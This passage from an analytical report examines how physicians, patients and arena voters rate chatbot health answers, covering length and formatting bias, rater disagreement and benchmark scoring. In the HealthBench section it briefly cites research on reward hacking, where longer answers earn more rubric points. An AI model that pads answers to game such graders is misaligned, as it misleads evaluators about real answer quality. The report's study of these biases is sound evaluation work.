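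But most of the specialists did not see the danger either. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three flagged the reply. The specialists raised 17 flags in 300 verdicts. If they had raised them at random, about one reply would have received two or more flags, and one did. With so few flags, this is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to think the specialists agreed on which replies were dangerous.

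The lower ratings don't show that the other two specialists noticed the problem, because each rating is the average of three specialists' scores. If the specialist who raised the flag took off two stars and the other two took off none, the average would fall by 0.67, almost exactly the drop in usefulness. So the patients may have missed no more than a typical specialist did.

The patients said whether a reply would have helped them. Nobody asked them to look for mistakes either, and a reply with a hidden risk can seem helpful. When Denecke and Gabarron asked members of the public directly about accuracy, many did reject inaccurate advice.

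A specialist who spots a risk in a source's replies may also still prefer that source. Even the chatbot's flagged replies averaged 3.84 for correctness, higher than the 3.55 that specialists gave the forum physicians overall.

### Cancer patients and oncologists

Expertise made more difference in a much larger Chinese study. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists. They gave GPT-4 the patients' messages and medical details, but not the oncologists' messages, and recorded its replies. Patients wanted an explanation, such as of a symptom or test result, in 2,364 consultations and help with a treatment decision in the other 1,893.

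Two oncologists, with seven and nine years of experience, rated the replies for accuracy, completeness and safety on three-level scales. They settled disagreements by consulting a third oncologist with 15 years of experience. Twenty patients undergoing cancer treatment rated completeness and trustworthiness on five-level scales, with two patients judging each consultation. Both groups also rated empathy on five levels. The researchers removed the chatbot's disclaimers and showed the raters the replies in random order.

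| Share of replies rated... | Panel | Education, physicians | Education, chatbot | Decisions, physicians | Decisions, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully accurate | Oncologists | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| fully complete | Oncologists | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| safe | Oncologists | 96.4% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| at least moderately complete | Patients | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
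| at least moderately trustworthy | Patients | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| "great" or "excellent" for empathy | Oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| "great" or "excellent" for empathy | Patients | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |

The patients trusted the two sources equally on education. They trusted the physicians far more on treatment decisions, although the oncologists on the panel saw hardly any difference in accuracy, completeness or safety.

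The published error counts don't support Bai and colleagues' report that the chatbot was significantly less accurate than physicians on decisions (P < .001) but not on education (P = .39). The reported result would suggest that patients could tell where the chatbot was weaker, since they turned against it only on decisions. But the oncologists found errors in 180 of the chatbot's education replies and 117 of the physicians', and in 59 of the chatbot's decision replies and 38 of the physicians'. Applied to these counts, the chi-square test that the researchers describe gives a P value of about .001 for education and about .1 for decisions, nearly the reverse of what they report. By the oncologists' verdicts, the chatbot was less accurate on education, where patients didn't mind it, and perhaps slightly less accurate on decisions, where they minded it a great deal.

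The patients may have noticed something real that the oncologists' scales did not measure. Many of the physicians' replies went to people they were already treating, whose history they knew, while the chatbot had only what the patient had written. Bai and colleagues give the example of a returning patient who mentions nausea or a poor appetite but not chemotherapy. The physician considers whether the treatment is the cause, while the chatbot may suggest a change of diet. This advice isn't false, but someone who has been through chemotherapy could easily find it inadequate.

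The oncologists' ratings also varied little, with more than nine in ten replies receiving the top mark on each three-level scale. Two people each rated more than 8,500 replies. If they did this within the study's two months, each rated about 140 a day, which would have left little time to consider how well a treatment plan suited the patient.

The two panels disagreed most about empathy. On education questions, the oncologists placed 76.2% of the chatbot's replies but only 6.4% of the physicians' in the top two levels. The patients slightly preferred the physicians on these questions and strongly preferred them on decisions. The patients' preference was unusual. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier studies and found that raters judged the AI more empathetic in five of six direct comparisons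 with physicians. In the four studies that could be pooled, the AI scored about one standard deviation higher.

Bai and colleagues think the oncologists credited the chatbot for adding words of comfort, lifestyle advice and reminders about check-ups. They suggest that patients had trouble finding the key information in its long replies. If so, length and a caring tone impressed the experts and put off the patients, the opposite of what people expect when they replace lay raters with experts. But they did not report reply lengths or test this explanation.

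Medical training may also be a poor qualification for judging empathy. An oncologist has to guess how a message will feel to a patient, while the patients on the panel could answer from experience. The German patients did find ChatGPT more empathetic than physicians, but those physicians were answering strangers on a website, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to write like one of them. Bai and colleagues did not give their chatbot this instruction.

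### One, four and 23 years of experience

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared three physicians at different career stages, rather than experts with patients. They were a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23. The three judged replies to 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to a drug information centre at a German university hospital in 2023.

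The centre's staff had written one reply to each question, and a senior physician had approved it. ChatGPT had written the other using GPT-3.5, which was already behind the best models of the time. The median length was 77 words for the staff replies and 186 for the chatbot's.

| | One year | Four years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' reply | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found an error in the chatbot's reply | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
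| Found an error in the physicians' reply | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Median quality of information, chatbot and physicians (out of 5) | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Median quality of language, chatbot and physicians (out of 5) | 4 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Recognised which reply came from AI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

All three raters almost always chose the physicians' reply. The two residents chose the chatbot's reply three times between them. The reported agreement figure implies that these were three different questions, so a majority vote would have gone to the physicians every time.

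The three raters agreed much less about errors than about preference. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can be used with three raters. Alpha was 0.94 for preference, 0.79 for quality of information and 0.49 for whether a reply contained an error. It was below zero for quality of language, partly because the specialist gave everyone lower marks.

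The researchers say that error detection reflected expertise, as they had expected. The specialist reported the most errors, but the resident with one year of experience reported more than the resident with four. Because the study had only one person at each level, the effects of experience and temperament can't be separated.

The specialist may have been stricter. He reported errors in the physicians' replies three times as often as the less experienced resident did, and the raters' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors. The gap between the two sources was 40.0 percentage points for the resident with one year of experience, 25.7 for the resident with four years and 38.6 for the specialist, who had 23 years. By that measure, the specialist told good replies from bad ones no better than the less experienced resident did. No independent check established which of the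 reported errors were real, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

Length accounts for some of the difference in error rates between the chatbot and the physicians. If the physicians had written 2.4 times as much and made errors at the same rate per word, the specialist would have found an error in about 36% of their replies instead of 17.1%, still well below the chatbot's 55.7%. Among the mistakes that two other investigators selected as the most important, the chatbot's were also worse. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, whereas the physicians had mostly left out a warning.

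Errors can't explain most of the residents' preferences. The less experienced resident found no error in 38 of the chatbot's replies and still rejected at least 37 of them. The other resident found none in 47 and rejected at least 45. The residents may have rejected these replies because they were too general for questions about particular patients.

In the drug study, the weaker reply was weak enough in other ways that a rater could miss every error and still choose correctly. That is why the error count could vary so much without changing which reply raters chose. Expertise changes a preference when the choice depends on an error that only some raters notice, as it often did in Wu and Aji's experiment.

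The preferences also show that physicians can consistently reject longer replies. A rule that always chose the longer reply would have predicted their preferences very poorly, since the chatbot wrote more than twice as much and physicians almost never preferred its replies. Length may still have influenced them, but the difference in quality may have outweighed it.

### Physicians who know that AI wrote the reply

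The physicians may have been unanimous because they could tell which replies came from the chatbot. They recognised them almost every time, although the researchers had removed the obvious clues and shuffled the order. All three physicians also co-wrote the study. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that distrust of AI may have influenced the ratings, and that length may have helped give the chatbot away. If so, length made these experts more likely to reject a reply.

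*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) provides some evidence of how much knowing the source matters. The details here come from the 2024 preprint. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer them too.

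Three physicians who knew the source of each reply rated the AI's replies significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference on any of these measures. Strictness alone doesn't explain the result, because a generally stricter group would have rated both sources lower. However, the two groups were made up of different people, and those who knew the source rated the AI's replies first and the doctors' later, so this was not a controlled experiment on the effect of labels.

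If the physicians in the drug study had the same distrust, their 97% to 100% figures overstate how badly the chatbot did, although calling insulin a painkiller would still be an error. An expert who prefers the shorter reply because it doesn't sound like a chatbot is relying on a surface cue, much as the substitution hypothesis predicts.

### What laypeople noticed in inaccurate advice

Shekar and colleagues also tested whether laypeople could tell accurate advice from inaccurate. Four physicians first judged whether each of the AI's 150 replies was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no, and the researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the replies as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then chose 30 of each, along with 30 replies from doctors, and showed each participant a random ten without naming the source. The results below come from 96 people recruited online.

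| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 46.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Participants who called the reply valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the reply (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

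Participants trusted the AI's less accurate replies about as much as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them. They rated these replies slightly below the accurate ones on every measure, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but 87% still called the less accurate replies valid.

Polish may explain this trust, but length can't, because the three kinds of reply were about equally long and the less accurate ones were, if anything, the shortest. Some of the doctors' replies contained typing errors and read like hurried notes, and participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI reply. An automatic readability score showed no significant difference, but such scores are based mostly on syllable counts and sentence length, so they wouldn't reflect a muddled explanation.

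The title suggests more certainty about what the physicians detected than the study supports. The four who sorted the replies knew that AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. A reply was also classed as "low accuracy" even if one physician said yes and three said maybe, so the category could include advice that none of them had called wrong. Participants who trusted such a reply were not necessarily making a mistake.

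The better comparison would be between laypeople and the six physicians who didn't know the source of the replies. Those physicians, like the participants, rated the AI's replies about as highly as the doctors' overall. But the preprint doesn't report how they rated the replies that the first four physicians had classed as inaccurate, so it can't show how many of the inaccuracies a physician would have caught from the text alone.

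In another experiment, the researchers randomly told 100 people that the replies came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the accurate AI replies more when they believed a doctor had written them, but not the inaccurate ones. This is another faint sign that laypeople noticed a difference in quality.

### Whether longer replies satisfied laypeople more

The role of length is easier to examine when replies vary widely in length, as they did in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The study used 59 messages patients sent to clinicians at Stanford. The clinicians' original replies averaged 254 characters, or two to three sentences, while the AI replies averaged 1,471 characters.

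Six clinicians rated the replies for quality of information and empathy. Thirty laypeople from a research registry rated how satisfied they were, giving the AI's replies 3.96 out of 5 and replies written by clinicians 3.05. Three members of each group rated each reply. Because the clinicians didn't rate satisfaction and the laypeople rated only satisfaction, the study can't show whether the groups disagreed. Kim and colleagues note that laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's replies on cardiology, while clinicians rated its replies on endocrinology highest. But laypeople's satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference that could easily be chance.

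The laypeople were more satisfied with longer replies when a clinician had written them. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more satisfaction. For the AI's replies, the increase was 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

The contrast is sharper per character, because the standard deviation of reply length was 199 characters for clinicians and 392 for the AI. If satisfaction varied about as much for both sources, a hundred extra characters went with roughly 0.12 standard deviations more satisfaction for a clinician's reply and 0.03 for an AI reply. Length also mattered more among short answers in the Compar:IA votes. An extra sentence in a short reply often answers something the earlier ones did not, while a patient may hardly notice it in a long reply.

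Kim and colleagues suggest that the extreme brevity of clinicians' replies lowered satisfaction, but the results by field don't fit this very well. Replies in internal medicine were the shortest, averaging 146 characters, yet their length had almost no relation to satisfaction (0.006). The relation was much stronger in cardiology (0.29) and endocrinology (0.31), where clinicians wrote more than twice as much. These figures are imprecise, though, because each field had fewer than 80 ratings of clinicians' replies.

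The content of the extra sentences may explain part of the effect. The clinicians were also writing to their own patients and could leave out what those patients already knew, a reason for brevity that the laypeople couldn't see. Kim and colleagues report their analysis of length only for the laypeople. They could have run it on the six clinicians' ratings of quality to test whether length mattered to experts too.

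## Physicians who disagree about the same answer

Several of the medical studies reduced three physicians' verdicts to an average or a majority, which hides how often the physicians disagreed. On the German health forum, for example, specialists rarely agreed about which replies were potentially harmful. When experts disagree, the expert judgment depends on which experts a developer asks and how it combines their votes.

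Physicians' agreement also depends on how they are asked to rate an answer. In *LONGQAEVAL* (also known as CQA-Eval), Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate the same medical answers as a whole and one sentence at a time. Rating by sentence raised their agreement about correctness. It also raised the scores of the shortest answers, which suggests that length had influenced the physicians' ratings of whole answers.

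### Whole answers and single sentences

The researchers took 100 questions that patients had asked on K Health, an online health service. Each had three answers: one prepared by doctors, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. The researchers told the models to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest doctor's answer, but the models still wrote more on average.

Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience in patient care, recruited on Upwork at $25 an hour, rated the answers. Three rated the answers to 50 questions, and the other three rated the rest. They judged whether each answer agreed with current medical knowledge (correctness), addressed the question (relevance) and communicated risks. In the sentence version, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer and could see the whole answer.

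Bologna and colleagues measured physicians' agreement on single sentences and on whole answers, combining each physician's sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer counted as incorrect if it had at least one incorrect sentence, as relevant if it had at least one relevant sentence, and as communicating risks if it had at least one sentence about a risk.

| Agreement (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
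|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The researchers suggest that a physician can check a fact within a sentence but has to consider sentences together to judge relevance. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, a physician has to think of what it should have mentioned, and neither method makes that easier.

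Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Bologna and colleagues propose saving time by rating only three sentences, because those ratings correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six. But the three sentences are among the six, so the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Three sentences chosen at random from an eight-sentence answer will also miss a single dangerous one more than half the time.

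### How much of the agreement is chance

The rise in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. Randolph's kappa, like the one Findeis and colleagues used, bases chance agreement only on the number of options (one half for two, one third for three). The usual kappa can give a very different result when nearly every answer passes.

The average correctness score per sentence was about 0.97. If that means physicians approved 97% of the sentences, two physicians who each approved a random 97% would agree 94% of the time. Their Randolph's kappa would be 0.88 with two rating options and 0.91 with three, almost exactly the reported figures, while a standard kappa would be zero. The physicians surely didn't rate at random, but these figures can't show that they agreed on which sentences were wrong.

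The average score for whole answers was about 0.88. If physicians had approved answers at random at that rate, kappa would have been about 0.68, compared with the reported 0.74. So agreement rose largely because physicians found fewer faults when they read sentence by sentence. By a similar calculation, much of the fall in agreement on relevance occurred because physicians approved sentences less often than whole answers.

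The choice of statistic also matters in other medical data. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that physicians judging answers from two small models had high raw agreement but lower agreement beyond chance. They judged most of those answers incorrect, so they would often have agreed by chance.

### What happened to the short answers

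The two methods gave noticeably different scores to the three sources. The table lists the whole-answer score first, then the sentence-by-sentence score. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Answers from | Average tokens | Correctness | Relevance | Communication of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 106 | 0.78, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.31 |
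| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.31 |

Physicians rated answers written by doctors as clearly less correct than the models' when they judged whole answers, but as at least as correct when they judged one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues suggest that the physicians had mistaken length for information, or had liked the models' style, and that rating single sentences helped them separate accuracy from elaboration. Wu and Aji's graduates may have made a similar mistake when they rated accuracy.

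The pattern across the three sources fits this explanation. Correctness rose by 0.21 for the shortest answers and 0.06 for the middle ones, and didn't change for the longest. But GPT-4's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the doctors', and the larger increase in length from GPT-4 to Llama made much less difference, so style may have mattered more than length. When asked what causes ringworm, the doctor said fungi, while GPT-4 named three genera of fungi. A physician might take the Latin names as a sign of accuracy, which would be the kind of surface cue the substitution hypothesis predicts.

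Omissions are another possible explanation. A physician who reads a whole answer can mark it down for leaving out an important exception, but can't do so when judging a single sentence. The definition of correctness didn't mention omissions, but a physician may still feel that an incomplete answer misrepresents medical knowledge. In that case, rating by sentence removed a legitimate objection along with any bias.

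The researchers suggest length bias as a hypothesis, but their comparison of average lengths can't show whether it is right. They could have tested whether longer answers from the same source got higher marks, or padded the doctors' answers without adding claims. The finding also covers only the physicians' judgments. GPT-4o judged the answers too, but the researchers report only how well it agreed with the physicians, not whether it also underrated the doctors' short answers.

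### One wrong sentence

Rating by sentence doesn't remove the influence of length if the rule for combining the ratings brings it back. Suppose that one sentence in 50 is wrong, whatever the length of the answer. If a single wrong sentence fails the answer, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = 0.98^n

where n is the number of sentences checked. An answer of four sentences passes 92% of the time and one of 12 sentences passes 78% of the time, although the second is just as accurate line by line. For a patient this may be the right standard, since one wrong dose can do harm however good the other sentences are. As a measure of a writer's accuracy, it penalises anyone who writes more.

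Bologna and colleagues checked at most six sentences per answer, which limits the penalty for longer answers. Length doesn't explain Llama's lower correctness score. With answers 37% longer than GPT-4's but the same error rate, Llama would have scored about 0.97 instead of 0.93.

The rule for risks favours longer answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to mention a risk. If each sentence has a 10% chance of mentioning one, a four-sentence answer passes 34% of the time and an eight-sentence answer 57%.

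Averaging over sentences avoids both effects but rewards padding. A four-sentence answer with one wrong sentence is 75% correct, and adding four harmless sentences raises that to 87.5%.

### Physician agreement in HealthBench

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria that a good answer to a health question should meet, such as recommending emergency care when the symptoms call for it. An AI grader checks each answer against these criteria. To test the grader, OpenAI also had physicians do some of the checking.

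Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Each verdict was on whether one answer met one criterion, and two physicians judged nearly every case. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians considered the criterion met 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. The usual kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, whereas Randolph's kappa would be 0.55.

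Borgohain and Mariathas also cite agreement of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's own analysis. Those figures are probably F1 scores, which OpenAI calculated by giving the rarer verdict, "not met", the same weight as the common one, so they can be lower than the raw agreement of about 77%.

These physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met an individual criterion. They didn't have to decide whether completeness matters more than brevity, because the benchmark assigns points to each criterion in advance. Physicians in *LONGQAEVAL* also disagreed about risks, even when risk was the only thing they were judging.

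Physicians disagreed partly because information was missing. They split in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the medicine was uncertain, they split in 13.4%, about the same as in cases with no uncertainty. They didn't disagree significantly more about longer answers than shorter ones, but this doesn't show whether longer answers passed more often. Judging cases in their own specialty made no detectable difference either, but the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician had rated.

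Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement specific to the case and chance variation in the physician's judgment. That figure is too high, because the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. A rough calculation from the split rate puts those differences at about 20 of the 81.8 points, which leaves about 61 for disagreement and chance variation.

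Agreement also varies by task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on a set about managing patients.

### Longer answers and higher scores

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), the successor to HealthBench, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. At least three physicians wrote and adjudicated the criteria for each task. This process settles disagreements before scoring, so a single final score can hide how contested some of the criteria were.

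HealthBench and its successor can both reward longer answers, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench, and 1.47 on its successor, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

Correcting for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. After the correction, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0.

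These scores come from the AI grader, so they don't show that physicians prefer long answers. The effect more likely comes from the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, while length had essentially no relation to criteria that require something to be absent. So if physicians list everything a good answer should mention, the benchmark can reward length even if nobody prefers long answers. If several physicians each add the points they care about, the list may favor an answer longer than any of them would want.

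In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges tended to score longer answers to the same question higher because those answers covered more of the criteria. Length alone did not raise scores, since a model whose answers were consistently 2.3 times as long as another's scored no better on average, at 0.868 against 0.875.

OpenAI estimated its correction by running models at different verbosity settings (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). A model that writes more usually also adds content, so the deduction penalizes useful additions as well as padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own adjustment, which the researchers estimated by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers.

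A short answer can also lose points for what it leaves out. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a medical system's answers on HealthBench Professional scored 0.47 on average when under 2,000 characters and 0.68 when between 2,000 and 3,000. The questions that received short answers may have differed from the others, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

### Error, priorities and noise

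Two physicians can disagree about an answer because one has made a mistake, because they want different things from it, or because one or both would have judged it differently on another day. Combining their votes works well in only some of these cases.

If the disagreement comes from error, a majority vote helps when each physician is usually right and they don't share the same blind spots. It works badly for dangers that most physicians miss. Suppose each of three physicians has an independent 30% chance of noticing a real danger. At least one will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will do so only 22% of the time. Acting on every warning brings more false alarms, so someone should check the evidence behind each one. Averaging the ratings would lower the answer's score only slightly, even if the mistake could be fatal.

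Differences in priorities are harder to resolve, because no fact would settle them. They also divided the experts in seven fields whom Xu and colleagues recruited. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their agreement, measured by a statistic related to kappa but designed for rating scales, was between 0.09 and 0.30, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists said they approached their work differently, emphasising safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context.

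Jafari and colleagues call averages of such ratings "arithmetic compromises". If one psychiatrist gives a response five points and another gives it one, the average of three makes the response look mediocre, although neither of them judged it so. With only three psychiatrists, it is hard to tell a professional philosophy from one person's habits. Some of the disagreement came from psychiatrists scoring consistently higher or lower than one another, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Such differences matter less for ranking responses if each rater is equally strict with all of them.

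If two physicians on a panel of three value completeness and the third values brevity, the majority will favour the fuller answer whenever the two qualities conflict, while a panel with the opposite mix would favour the shorter one. Recruiting more physicians gives a steadier estimate of the profession's average preference, but doesn't show which preference serves patients better. A developer would do better to decide how much brevity matters for its users, or to report how the physicians split.

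Averaging is meant for disagreement caused by noise. To measure that noise, a researcher has to show the same physician the same answer twice. Borgohain and Mariathas had no repeat verdicts, but Bologna and colleagues had each of their six physicians rate six answers again at the end of the study.

The physicians repeated their own verdicts on the correctness of whole answers 97% of the time, while two different physicians agreed about 83% of the time (converted from a kappa of 0.74 on three options). This gap suggests lasting differences in knowledge or standards. On risks, they repeated their own verdicts only 47% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so much of that disagreement may be noise. These comparisons are only suggestive because there were just 36 repeated verdicts per question.

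Averaging experts' ratings can make an AI judge look better than it is. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, points out that a judge may agree with the average of two experts more than the experts agree with each other simply because the average is less noisy.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the physicians share, and majority voting makes it more visible. Suppose each physician, choosing between two equally good answers, picks the longer one 60% of the time, like the hypothetical experts at the start of the report. If they vote independently, the majority will pick the longer answer 65% of the time with three physicians and 75% with eleven.

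## Clinicians and scientists voting on chatbot answers to their own questions

In most of the medical studies, physicians had to guess what somebody else needed from an answer. On some voting sites, professionals ask questions from their own work and choose between two anonymous answers. They know what they wanted to find out, so they should need surface cues less. But each voter sees different answers, so researchers can't compare an expert's choice with a layperson's on the same pair and have to estimate the effect of length and formatting with a regression.

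### How each site checks expertise

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports votes from a site that admits only clinicians. Voters sign in through Doximity, a network for medical professionals that links accounts to US licences, or enter their US healthcare provider identification number, which the site checks automatically. Clinicians in other countries submit credentials that nobody verifies. Sixty-two percent of voters have at least five years of licensed experience.

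*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on the answers. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site is also open to the public and counts votes from anyone who consents and passes a check for anomalous voting. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 of these later votes. They could judge 133 and considered 9% wrong.

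The Expert leaderboard on Arena (formerly LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena) started on 5 November 2025 and uses the 5.5% of prompts that stand out for reasoning depth and specificity, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena classifies the prompts but describes no check on the people who write them. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* calls these people "expert users", and many probably are experts, but a student could paste in an exam question and then vote on the answers.

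Scale, a company that supplies training data, knows more about its voters. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the latest job title on each voter's résumé as evidence of expertise, and an AI classifier sorted each title into one of 12 professions.

| Site | Voters | Evidence of expertise | Votes | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena | 357 clinicians | US licence or provider number; unverified elsewhere | 1,571 | 1 November 2025 |
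| SciArena | 102 researchers, then the public | Two publications, for the first group | 20,832 | 11 January 2026 |
| Arena Expert | Anyone | None; the prompt must look expert-level | 5.5% of Arena's prompts | 5 November 2025 |
| Scale Showdown | Scale's contributors | Job title on a résumé | 108,176 | 30 November 2025 |

The SciArena total appears to include both groups of voters. Arena has far more votes than the other sites, with more than 82 million across all its leaderboards by 29 June 2026.

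### Adding style to the model of who wins

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a way of ranking models that allows for style. The calculation estimates the strength of every model and the effect of style at the same time:

logit P(A wins) = r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two models' ratings, each z is the difference between their answers in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. Without the z terms, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo but fits all the votes at once. LMSYS began with four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Wu and colleagues also recorded whether an answer contained citations.

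Wu and colleagues measured the difference in length by subtracting one answer's length from the other's and dividing by the sum of the two. Answers of 6,000 and 4,000 characters give 2,000/10,000, or 0.2. They then put these differences on a common scale, so that γ is the effect of one standard deviation, and found the ratings and weights that together best fit the votes. The resulting ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

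The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the length and formatting of each model's answers vary from question to question. If one model always wrote twice as much as every rival, the votes would not show whether it won because of length or quality.

The γ for length corresponds to b at the start of the report, but there is no equivalent of c for the quality of each answer, only a rating for each model's average strength. A preference for more complete answers can therefore be mistaken for a preference for longer ones, as with Xu and colleagues' specialists.

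### How much length counted

| Votes | Weight on length | Chance that an answer one standard deviation longer beats an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| MedArena, clinicians | 0.118 | 53% |
| SciArena, researchers | 0.141 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena, public | 0.25 | 56% |
| Vision Arena, public, questions about images | 0.27 | 57% |
| Search Arena, public, answers with web search | 0.33 | 58% |

Zhao and colleagues cite the figures for the public sites from earlier papers, and the percentages are calculated from the weights. They conclude that SciArena has less length bias than the public sites. Taken at face value, the figures show that both groups of professionals gave length about half as much weight as the Chatbot Arena public did.

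The clinicians' figure is too imprecise to support that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.073 to 0.322, so it is compatible with both no effect of length and the public's 0.25. Wu and colleagues found no significant effect and inferred that length adds little to perceived quality when other factors are held constant. With 1,571 votes, they could easily have missed an effect as large as the public's.

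Before any adjustment, the answers clinicians preferred on MedArena were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the rejected answers. Some of that gap may exist because the stronger models wrote more. Clinicians may also have liked certain models partly because their answers were longer, in which case the regression would have included some of the effect of length in those models' ratings.

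SciArena has enough votes for a more precise estimate, but its unit of length may differ from Chatbot Arena's. If both sites measure length in standard deviations, the unit is smaller where competing answers are closer in length. That is probably the case on SciArena, which gives both models the same question and the same 30 passages from papers and abstracts. If its standard deviation were 56% of Chatbot Arena's, voters who were equally sensitive to length on both sites would produce the weights in the table.

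The tasks also differ, so part of the gap between SciArena and Chatbot Arena may come from the kind of question rather than the kind of voter. In August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default, after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat on the same site.

Careless voting is a less likely explanation for why the researchers gave length little weight. For 400 comparisons from SciArena's first phase, Zhao and colleagues asked another expert with a similar background to vote, and the two agreed 82% of the time. When the original voters judged the same comparisons again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. This consistency is some reason to believe that length really did sway the researchers less, which would also fit MultiPref, where experts had a slightly weaker preference for verbose answers.

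### Bold text and the time to read

Formatting had a much clearer effect than length on the clinicians' votes. Bold text had a weight of 0.631 (95% interval 0.297 to 1.008), so an answer with one standard deviation more bold text would beat an otherwise equal answer 65% of the time. Lists had a weight of −0.399 (−0.751 to −0.053), so an answer with one standard deviation more list formatting would win only 40% of the time.

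Clinicians are unlikely to love bold text and dislike lists as much as the regression suggests. Chatbots often use the two together, so the regression may have overestimated the effect of bold text and offset this with a negative weight on lists. An answer with one standard deviation more of both would win about 56% of the time, which is probably a more reliable estimate of the effect of heavy formatting.

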